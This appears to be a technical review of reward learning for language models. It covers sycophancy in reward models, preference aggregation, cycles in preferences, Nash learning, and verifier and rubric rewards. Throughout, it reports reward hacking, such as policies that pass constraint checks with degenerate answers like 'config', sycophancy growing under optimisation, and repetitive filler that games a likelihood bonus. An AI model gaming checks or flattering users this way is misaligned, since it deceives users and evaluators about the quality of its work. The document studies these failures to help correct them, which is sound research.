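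Shapira and colleagues found a similar bias in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. Suppose a user suggests that the sky reflects the sea, and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. If agreement scores 0.5 higher than correction, the best policy at β = 1 agrees 41% of the time. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase, but they haven't trained a model with it. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy could exploit any errors the detector makes.

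OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said it will block launches over behaviour problems like this, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

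### How to tell that an unobserved reward has fallen

Nobody can directly observe a fall in the latent reward, but a developer can compare the learned reward with evidence of quality that played no part in training. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, complain that people often skip this step and assume that a model is improving as long as its reward goes up, although reward models typically predict only 60–75% of held-out comparisons correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a rising score as a hypothesis about quality, which a developer tests by regularly collecting independent judgements and checking whether they still correlate with the score. A weakening correlation is a warning even if the average score is rising.

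The independent evidence is easiest to get when answers are either right or wrong. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model through GRPO training on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had gone from right to wrong, and 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a reader without the answer key might well have thought them better.

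Most instructions have no reference answer to check against, so the evidence has to come from people or from another model. AlpacaFarm's human evaluation cost $242 per policy and had a standard error of about 1.7 points, so if two checkpoints are evaluated independently, a drop of less than about five points between them could be due to chance. A second reward model is cheaper, but it may have the same faults as the first if it was trained on the same comparisons, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a language model that had not been trained on their comparisons.

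Even a large and careful human evaluation detects only what its judges notice and care about. If people prefer the rambling paragraph B to the single correct sentence A, new comparisons will show the win rate rising as the policy drifts towards B, just as the A/B tests favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. The decline in instruction following would show up only in other evidence, such as a count of the sentences in a response to someone who had asked for a single sentence.

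## Is there a single latent reward when people disagree?

The latent reward might be a real quantity in one judge's mind, with $R(x,y)$ measuring how well a response meets that judge's standard. Or it might be a statistical summary of many people's judgements, which needn't match what any one of them thinks. A developer could in principle work out a single judge's standard by asking enough questions, but the summary depends on whom the developer asks, which responses those people compare, and how training combines their choices.

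The usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, attributes every split in opinion to noise around one fixed $R$. Halpern and colleagues object that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as errors about a shared truth. Suppose 73% of annotators choose response A over response B. They might all assign A a reward 1 higher than B's and each pick B 27% of the time by mistake, or 73% might firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. The reward model's loss is the same in both cases. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish them, because people would repeat their choice only 61% of the time in the first case and always in the second. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers could come from either cause or a mixture of both.

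Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write out the alternative. Each of $n$ annotators has a separate reward $R_i$, and the pooled probability of a choice is the average

$$\bar P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma\big(R_i(x,y_1)-R_i(x,y_0)\big).$$

For any one pair, some reward difference fits this average. If half the annotators have a reward difference of 3 and the other half −3, the pooled probability is 0.5 and the fitted difference is 0, the same as if every annotator were indifferent. Across several pairs, there may be no single reward that fits all the averages.

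### What training does with the disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the instructions the annotator was following are another. A reward model trained on such data still has to give each response one score, so it must combine the judgements somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, which comes from a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating a random alternative:

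$$B(y)=\mathbb E_{y'\sim\mu_x}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the distribution of responses that people compare for instruction $x$, and $P$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the developer knows $P$ for every pair, and the reward model can give each response any score at all. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

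$$B(y)=\mathbb E_{y'\sim\mu_x}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big].$$

The fitted model therefore predicts the right average win rate for every response, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The function $f(t)=\mathbb E_{y'\sim\mu_x}[\sigma(t-r(y'))]$ always rises with $t$ and is the same for every response. Since $B(y)=f(r(y))$, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for $B(y)$ back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with stating the theorem for RLHF.

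For example, suppose the instruction asks for a toast for a sister's wedding. Response X is full of teasing jokes, Y is warm with one or two jokes, and Z is formal. Of the annotators, 60% rank them X, Y, Z, and the other 40%, who dislike teasing, rank them Y, Z, X. If every pair is equally common in the data, training gives these results:

| Comparison | Share who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
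|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| X over Z | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Y over Z | 1.00 | 0.82 |

X wins 60% of the time against both Y and Z, so a majority prefers it to each alternative, and its Borda count is 0.6. Y wins 40% of the time against X and always against Z, which gives it a higher count of 0.7. Z's count is 0.2. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z, so the reward model wrongly predicts that most people prefer Y to X. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF without a KL penalty then produces a model that always writes the response with the highest Borda count. Here that is Y, the warm toast, although 60% of people prefer X, the jokes.

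### Is the warm toast the right answer?

Nobody ranks Y last, but 40% of people rank X last. If everyone values a first choice at 2, a second at 1 and a third at 0, Y also has the highest average value, 1.4 against 1.2 for X. Borda's rule tends to favour compromises like Y and to rank responses that divide people lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Each response's value to a person must equal its average plus a random deviation, and the deviations must be independent and have the same distribution for every response. The condition is plausible for careless mistakes, but it doesn't hold for the toasts, because people disagree more about X than about Y.

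One argument against Y is that 60% of the annotators prefer X. If they cared far more than the others, with X worth 10 to them and Y only 1, X would also have the higher average value. The comparisons don't record how much people care. Halpern and colleagues mention another classic complaint about Borda's rule, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents.

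Ignoring strength of preference can also hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it adds 1.2 units per user on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training removes it. They also prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when a majority prefers the more valuable response in every pair. They don't conclude that developers should simply maximise average value, since that could give great influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

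Another objection is that the result depends on which responses people are shown. Without Z, X beats Y 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random, with X and Y equally common, Y gets the higher reward once Z makes up more than a fifth of the draws, even though nobody ranks Z first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this sensitivity to the sampled comparisons a key limitation of RLHF.

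This matters for language models because they often write many versions of the same answer. If half the sampled toasts were slight rewordings of Z, Y would gain an advantage unrelated to what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many similar neighbors, so adding a near-copy barely changes the learned rewards. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity.

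Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like X best pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and X would come first with 0.6.

Developers can change the rule without changing the loss by collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice, as some do. Halpern and colleagues show that training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Under this rule, X comes first. Dong and colleagues cite a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects majorities when a single person labels each comparison. With one label per pair, a response's Borda count is its share of wins, so a response that wins every comparison must come first. But one person's label is an unreliable sign of what the majority prefers. If a different random annotator judged each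 pair of toasts, X would win both of its comparisons only 36% of the time.

All these results assume that each response can have any score. A real network scores every response with the same weights, which can break even the weakest guarantee. For reward models that apply a linear formula to fixed features, Halpern and colleagues report examples in which every annotator prefers one response but the trained model scores the other higher. This happens because fitting the other comparisons moves the shared weights in the wrong direction for that pair.

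### Preferences that go in a circle

In the toast example, a developer could find a reward that followed the majority, but sometimes no such reward exists. Suppose a third of annotators rank the toasts X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the mathematician who studied such votes in the 1780s.

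No assignment of one number per response can reproduce it, because X's reward would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. Dong and colleagues make the same point with the log-odds. Each of the three preferences implies a reward difference of $\log 2$, so the differences around the circle should add up to $3\log 2$, or 2.08. But for any reward,

$$[r(X)-r(Y)]+[r(Y)-r(Z)]+[r(Z)-r(X)]=0.$$

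With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three toasts the same reward. RLHF would then leave the reference policy's probabilities for them unchanged.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, some reward ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough.

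They then ask how often cycles arise. There are six ways to rank three responses, and in a simulation about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among those rankings produced a cycle. For $n$ responses and a panel of at least three labelers, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. This holds if each labeler's ranking is completely random. It also holds if labelers build their rankings by repeatedly drawing the next response with probability proportional to its popularity, as long as all the popularity weights stay between two fixed limits.

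Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model can't fully capture human preferences, but the theorem is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. It requires only one cycle, and a hundred responses contain 161,700 triples in which one could occur. In the version with popularity weights, the chance that a random person ranks one response above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, with the logarithm of popularity as the reward, so the population from which the panel is drawn has no cycles. Cycles arise because a small panel is a random sample, and with enough responses of similar popularity, at least one triple is almost certain to be cyclic. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a reward model to fit a few people's votes perfectly, but data are needed to determine whether whole populations have cyclic preferences.

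### How often people and models are intransitive

The human evidence is limited and mixed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 models, after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. The votes had more cyclic structure than chance would produce (p = 0.008). But these cycles are between models, not between responses to one instruction. They could arise even if everyone agreed about every response, because one model might beat another mainly on coding questions and lose to a third mainly on poems.

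By contrast, *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphic designs, provides some evidence for a shared ordering. If the designers had ranked at random, 21.1% of the cases would have contained a cycle. The observed rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria and significantly below it on four. A population split into opposing factions should produce more cycles than chance, so the paper concludes that the designers had a weak common ordering with individual noise around it. The result may not hold for text, though one might have expected factions in design taste.

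Disagreement can be systematic without producing cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ordering. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favoured doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people over children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% followed neither pattern. These dilemmas are unusually divisive, so the split is weak evidence about disagreement over requests for recipes or summaries. Still, a single average reward would hide the second group's preferences.

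*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language models as judges, having them compare long answers to questions and checking for cycles of three. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are for individual judges, so they can't be used to estimate how often a group of people would produce a cycle.

In nearly all their tests of seven open-weight models, Chawla and colleagues found that such inconsistencies were more than noise around one ordering. They used a condition that every model of the Bradley–Terry type must satisfy. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The language models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt's wording and the order of the options fixed. They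 broke it on questions of fact as well as questions of value. When comparing the populations of 50 American cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had several rankings, with Denver third in two of them and forty-first in the most common one. A developer who replaces human annotators with a language model may therefore introduce inconsistencies that don't come from disagreement between people.

### When one reward is enough

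None of these problems arises if people share one reward and differ only by Bradley–Terry noise. The response with the highest reward then has the highest Borda count and beats every other response by a majority, so all the rules above choose it. Halpern and colleagues accept that single-reward methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Many ordinary instructions are like this. For example, few people would prefer the false explanation of the sky's colour to the true one. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers who hadn't contributed training data almost as well as the choices of those who had, which suggests that the labelers shared many of the same standards.

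A more detailed reward model isn't necessarily more accurate when people disagree. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from pooled preferences that no single reward can fit. On people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the first part shrank as the representation became more detailed, while the second grew. Total avoidable error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A less detailed model can avoid a cycle in the pooled preferences by treating the responses in that cycle as the same.

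The defence is weakest on the comparisons where disagreement is concentrated. If people agreed completely on 95% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, two randomly chosen annotators would agree 97.5% of the time. A developer who looked only at that overall figure would have no reason to suspect that the single reward favoured one side on the 5% of comparisons where people were evenly split.

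### Distributions and separate rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to find such cases without knowing who made each judgement. Their reward model outputs a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a comparison in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

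$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^+)-\mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{s(y^+)^2+s(y^-)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ suggests that the response's value depends on hidden context. More data need not shrink it, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of comparisons. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values.

They tested both on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied to each comparison. To see how the two standards conflict, they used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful response to a harmless prompt.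 The distributional results are for the second version.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The cautious score is the value that a response's reward has only a 1% chance of falling below, so it is low for an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. The improvement came from this caution, since the same model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its mean score. They tested only the reward models' scores, not policies trained on them. The method also detected the mixture of standards. The response itself explained 0.63 and 0.53 of the variation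 in reward for models trained on one kind of data, but 0.41 for the model trained on both.

Caution works better for disagreements about harm than for other disagreements. It could make matters worse for the college chatbot by lowering the score of the Pell Grant information because some users dislike it.

Another approach is to learn several rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices and fit a reward to each group. Other methods fit a small set of rewards that together reproduce the observed percentages, without assigning anyone to a group. With the original 60–40 split over the toasts, two rewards would let a chatbot offer the jokes to one group and the warm toast to the other, so everyone would get their first choice. If the user's preference is unknown, the chatbot can show both toasts or ask.

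Personalisation takes this further by giving each user a separate reward. No user supplies enough comparisons to train a whole network, so these methods share most of the learning between users. One common form is

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,r_k(x,y),$$

where everyone's data train the $K$ component rewards $r_k$, and a handful of comparisons from user $u$ determines the weights $w_{u,k}$. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised rewards may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. They also don't help when many people must share one response, such as a company's public statement.

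Learning about groups requires data that link several judgements to the same person. With one comparison per annotator, a population that doesn't care which response it gets looks the same as one split between two camps with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in a population. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at least four responses at a time, so rankings like theirs contain several linked comparisons, but the usual loss doesn't take into account that the same person made them.

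### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback drops the scalar reward. The developer trains a model to predict $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ from both responses together, then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither player can do better by changing strategy. In practice, the policy trains against responses from its earlier versions, with a KL penalty for each player.

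When a third of people hold each ranking in the cycle, the equilibrium policy writes each toast a third of the time. No other policy can win more than half of its comparisons against it. If a policy always wrote X, an opponent could always write Z and win two thirds of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when no single response beats every other by a majority. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences.

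Nash learning preserves them only when no response beats all the others. With the 60–40 split, X beats both alternatives, so a model trained this way always produces X, which 40% of people like least. RLHF, which ranks responses by Borda count, would have chosen the compromise. Someone who thinks the majority should decide will prefer the Nash result, and someone who wants to avoid strong objections may prefer RLHF's.

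Halpern and colleagues report a more general argument for Nash learning. They assume that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and use $\eta$ to measure how closely people's choices follow those rewards. They evaluate a method by the ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the policy it chooses. For large $\eta$, this ratio can be about $\eta$ or worse under RLHF without a KL penalty, but no worse than about $\eta/2$ under Nash learning. No method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't show that Nash learning does better on typical instructions.

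Predicting preferences from pairs is also expensive. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each response several numbers instead of one. With two numbers, $v=(v_1,v_2)$ for one response and $w=(w_1,w_2)$ for the other, the log-odds of preferring the first are

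$$v_1w_2-v_2w_1.$$

If the second number is 1 for every response, this reduces to $v_1-w_1$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses are represented by arrows pointing in evenly spaced directions around a circle, each beats the next, and the model reproduces the cycle. In the researchers' tests, it predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. But they had to construct those cycles, so the tests don't show how often real annotators' choices would need such a model.

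Two numbers per response are not always enough to represent preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built cycles from an existing dataset by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, then added a fourth response that beat the other three. The two-number model failed to learn the cycle, because no arrow in a plane can beat three others spaced evenly around the circle. The paper's own model, which represents the shared ordering and the cycle separately, learned both.

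## Can programmed checks and rubrics supply the reward instead?

People who disagree about which wedding toast is best can still agree on whether a toast has fewer than 100 words. A program can count the words, so nobody has to estimate this part of the reward from comparisons. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides an instruction into a request, such as explaining why the sky is blue, and constraints on the response, such as using exactly five numbers. Developers can train on a verifier reward, which a program computes by checking the constraints. For requirements that no program can check, they can use a rubric reward, for which a language model usually scores the response against a written list of criteria.

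### Checking constraints with a program

IFEval, a widely used test, has about 500 prompts with 25 types of checkable constraint on things like length, format and keywords. IFBench adds 58 new types to test whether a model can obey constraints it hasn't practised. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a model at Amazon, gives figures consistent with this. GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available model, scored 83.0% on IFEval but 33.6% on IFBench, though some of that gap may come from IFBench's constraints being harder.

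Each constraint has a small program that returns 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Training can use the average of these results as the reward:

$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i(y)$$

Here $v_i(y)$ is the result for constraint $i$. Suppose the instruction is "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, and use the word 'scatters'."

| Response | One sentence | Has "scatters" | Verifier reward |
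|---|---|---|---|
| One correct sentence saying that air scatters blue light more than red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A correct but rambling paragraph that includes the word | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "The sky reflects the colour of the sea." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "It scatters." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program makes no mistakes here, yet "It scatters." gets full marks, and the rambling explanation ties with the falsehood.

Training on such a reward can make the model worse. The original instruction asked only for one sentence, and the reference policy writes A (correct), B (correct but rambling) and C (false) with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A and C pass the check and B fails. Under a very weak KL penalty, the optimal policy for this check never writes B and keeps A and C in their old proportions, so their probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. Constraint satisfaction rises from 50% to 100%, while the expected latent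 reward falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

### High constraint scores and poor answers

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They gave leading models IFBench prompts and had three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. All the models they tested without constraints answered well, and adding the constraints lowered ratings most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

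In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation rated 9.33 when given only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the constraint but was rated 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, so it would count this response as a success.

The judges rated each response as an answer to the request without the constraint, so some of the drop may be unavoidable when the constraint is awkward to obey. That doesn't justify the five numbers, since a good explanation can easily contain exactly five.

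Training on verifier rewards is a plausible cause. OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, includes three pairs of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with such rewards. In all three, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers than the earlier DPO checkpoint. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint checks.

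The researchers' own training runs do isolate it. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They used GRPO on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five checkable constraints. The table gives averages over the five settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol judging quality. CALIF is the researchers' correction.

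| | Before training | Checks alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction on IFBench (of 100) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Response quality (of 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality where the model newly passed | | −2.05 | −0.28 |
| Change in quality where it already passed | | −1.26 | +0.01 |

Training on the checks alone lowered quality in every setting, even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints. Quality fell most for constraints on words, which were hardest for the models. Responses to those prompts also became much shorter, and the average response from the smallest model without reasoning fell from 485 tokens to 152. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, this model gave a short explanation that passed the check before training, but answered only "config" afterward.

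### The missing term and CALIF

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the checks leave out. Let $q$ be the request and $c$ the constraints. The probability of a response given both is

$$p(y\mid q,c)=\frac{p(c\mid y,q)\,p(y\mid q)}{p(c\mid q)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximises

$$\log p(c\mid y,q)+\log p(y\mid q).$$

The first term is high for responses that satisfy the constraints, and the verifier reward stands in for this term. The second term is high for responses that would be likely if the user had made the request without constraints. "It scatters." and a full explanation may both satisfy the constraints, and only the second term, which the verifier reward omits, distinguishes them.

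The researchers estimate the second term with a language model, the reference policy. They give it the request without the constraints and compute the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell$. When they added a bonus that grows with $\ell$ to the smallest model's reward, training produced another shortcut. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and filled up with repeated phrases, which are easy to predict and so have a high $\ell$. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 reached with the checks alone.

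CALIF, short for "calibrated likelihood for instruction following", rewards a range of likelihoods instead. Before training, the reference policy writes one response to the full instruction and another to the request alone. Scoring both against the request alone gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0\le\ell_1$, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{ver}} & \ell<\ell_0\\ r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[r_{\text{ver}}>0] & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

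with $\alpha=0.1$. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a response that meets no constraint gets no bonus. Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −1.0 and three responses satisfy every constraint. A curt one with $\ell=-5$ gets 1, a natural explanation with $\ell=-1.2$ gets 1.1, and a repeated phrase with $\ell=-0.5$ gets nothing.

When the bonus is the only difference between the responses to a prompt, GRPO's scaling of rewards makes a bonus of 0.1 count as much as a larger one. That may be why values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1 all improved constraint satisfaction while preserving quality. On the smallest model, quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 without the lower bound and to 3.51 without the upper one.

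A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. For the smallest model, the strongest penalty tested kept quality at 3.98 but raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF raised it to 28.78 with a quality of 4.01. On three tests whose criteria cover more than checkable constraints, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checks alone did so in 14.

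CALIF improved constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points instead of 17.95, less than half as much. It also assumes that the starting model answers plain requests well. An answer that improves on the model's usual one earns no more than the fixed bonus, and earns nothing if its likelihood is above the upper bound. The method therefore mainly protects quality that earlier training produced. The experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much protection larger models need.

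### Writing and scoring a rubric

A rubric can describe the substance of an answer as well as its form. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes fixed principles that apply to every instruction from criteria written for one instruction. Some systems also rewrite their criteria during training. Experts can write the criteria, as they did for AdvancedIF, a test of complex instructions, but for large training sets a language model usually writes them.

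*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model compare a stronger model's response with the policy's and write criteria for what the policy's response missed. Each criterion is meant to contain the knowledge needed to apply it. For example, a judge can apply "says that air scatters blue light more than red" just by looking for that statement, whereas "gives an accurate explanation of why the sky is blue" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate.

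The judge usually answers yes or no for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend in *Autorubric* asking about each criterion separately, so that an impression of one quality doesn't affect the verdict on another. Even then, judges make many errors. On 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers, Gemini-3-Flash matched the human graders' marks 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% with five graded examples in the prompt. Two judge models agreed on 78.5% of their decisions about research reports.

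One common way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum, with negative weights for faults:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ applies to the response, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for the sky instruction has three criteria: the response gives the right mechanism, it is one sentence, and it contains a false claim. The table shows the rewards under two sets of weights, with the criteria in that order.

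| Response | Weights 3, 2 and −3 | Weights 1, 3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct sentence | 1 | 1 |
| B: correct but rambling | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| C: false sentence | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The verdicts are identical and correct in both columns, but the rambling explanation scores higher than the falsehood under the first set of weights and lower under the second. A rubric makes this trade-off visible, but whoever sets the weights still has to choose between the two rankings.

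Developers can avoid weighting the criteria by giving a reward only when a response meets all of them. A weak model may then never earn a reward, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met avoids this, but gives equal scores to responses that fail in different ways. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares the two rewards on small models, using programs for checkable constraints and a judge for the rest. The choice mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Its IFEval score was 70.6% before training, 68.2% after training with the fractional reward, and 76.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward.

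The same experiments compared reinforcement learning with imitation and DPO. On a test of several kinds of constraint, Qwen2.5-7B started at 51.1%. DPO left the score unchanged, SFT on a stronger model's responses raised it to 52.8%, and reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 69.4%. The training data included prompts from the same source as this test. On AdvancedIF, reinforcement learning raised the share of responses that met every criterion only from 29.5% to 32.1%, compared with 30.8% for DPO.

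### Comparing checks, judges and reward models

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested what a judge adds to programmed checks. Its 22,000 instructions had an average of 6.2 constraints each, most of which a language model had derived from existing responses. About 78% of the constraints concerned things such as style and content, which need a judge. The researchers checked length, format and keywords with programs, used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to judge everything else, and averaged the two results. They then trained a Tülu 3 model that had only been through SFT. CFBench is a test with a wide range of constraint types.

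| Reward | IFEval (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 63 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 59 |
| Judge only, for the constraints that need one | 76.2 | 73 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 70 |
| Programs and judge, each for its own constraints | 84.5 | 72 |

Training with programmed checks alone raised the score on checkable constraints but lowered it on the wider range. Adding the judge reversed that decline, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 7.9% to 22.0%. A second model trained with both programs and the judge fell from 16.6% to 15.5% on AlpacaEval, so the method doesn't reliably improve general quality. It did avoid the collapse that Yoon and colleagues found with programmed checks alone.

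Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of reward on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had been through SFT. They wrote rubrics for users' original instructions and for versions rewritten to have more definite answers. The last two columns give scores on Arena-Hard's two sets of open-ended prompts.

| Reward | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
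| Programmed checks | 89.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Reward model | 78.7 | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Reward model with a length penalty | 79.6 | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics, original instructions | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics, rewritten instructions | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

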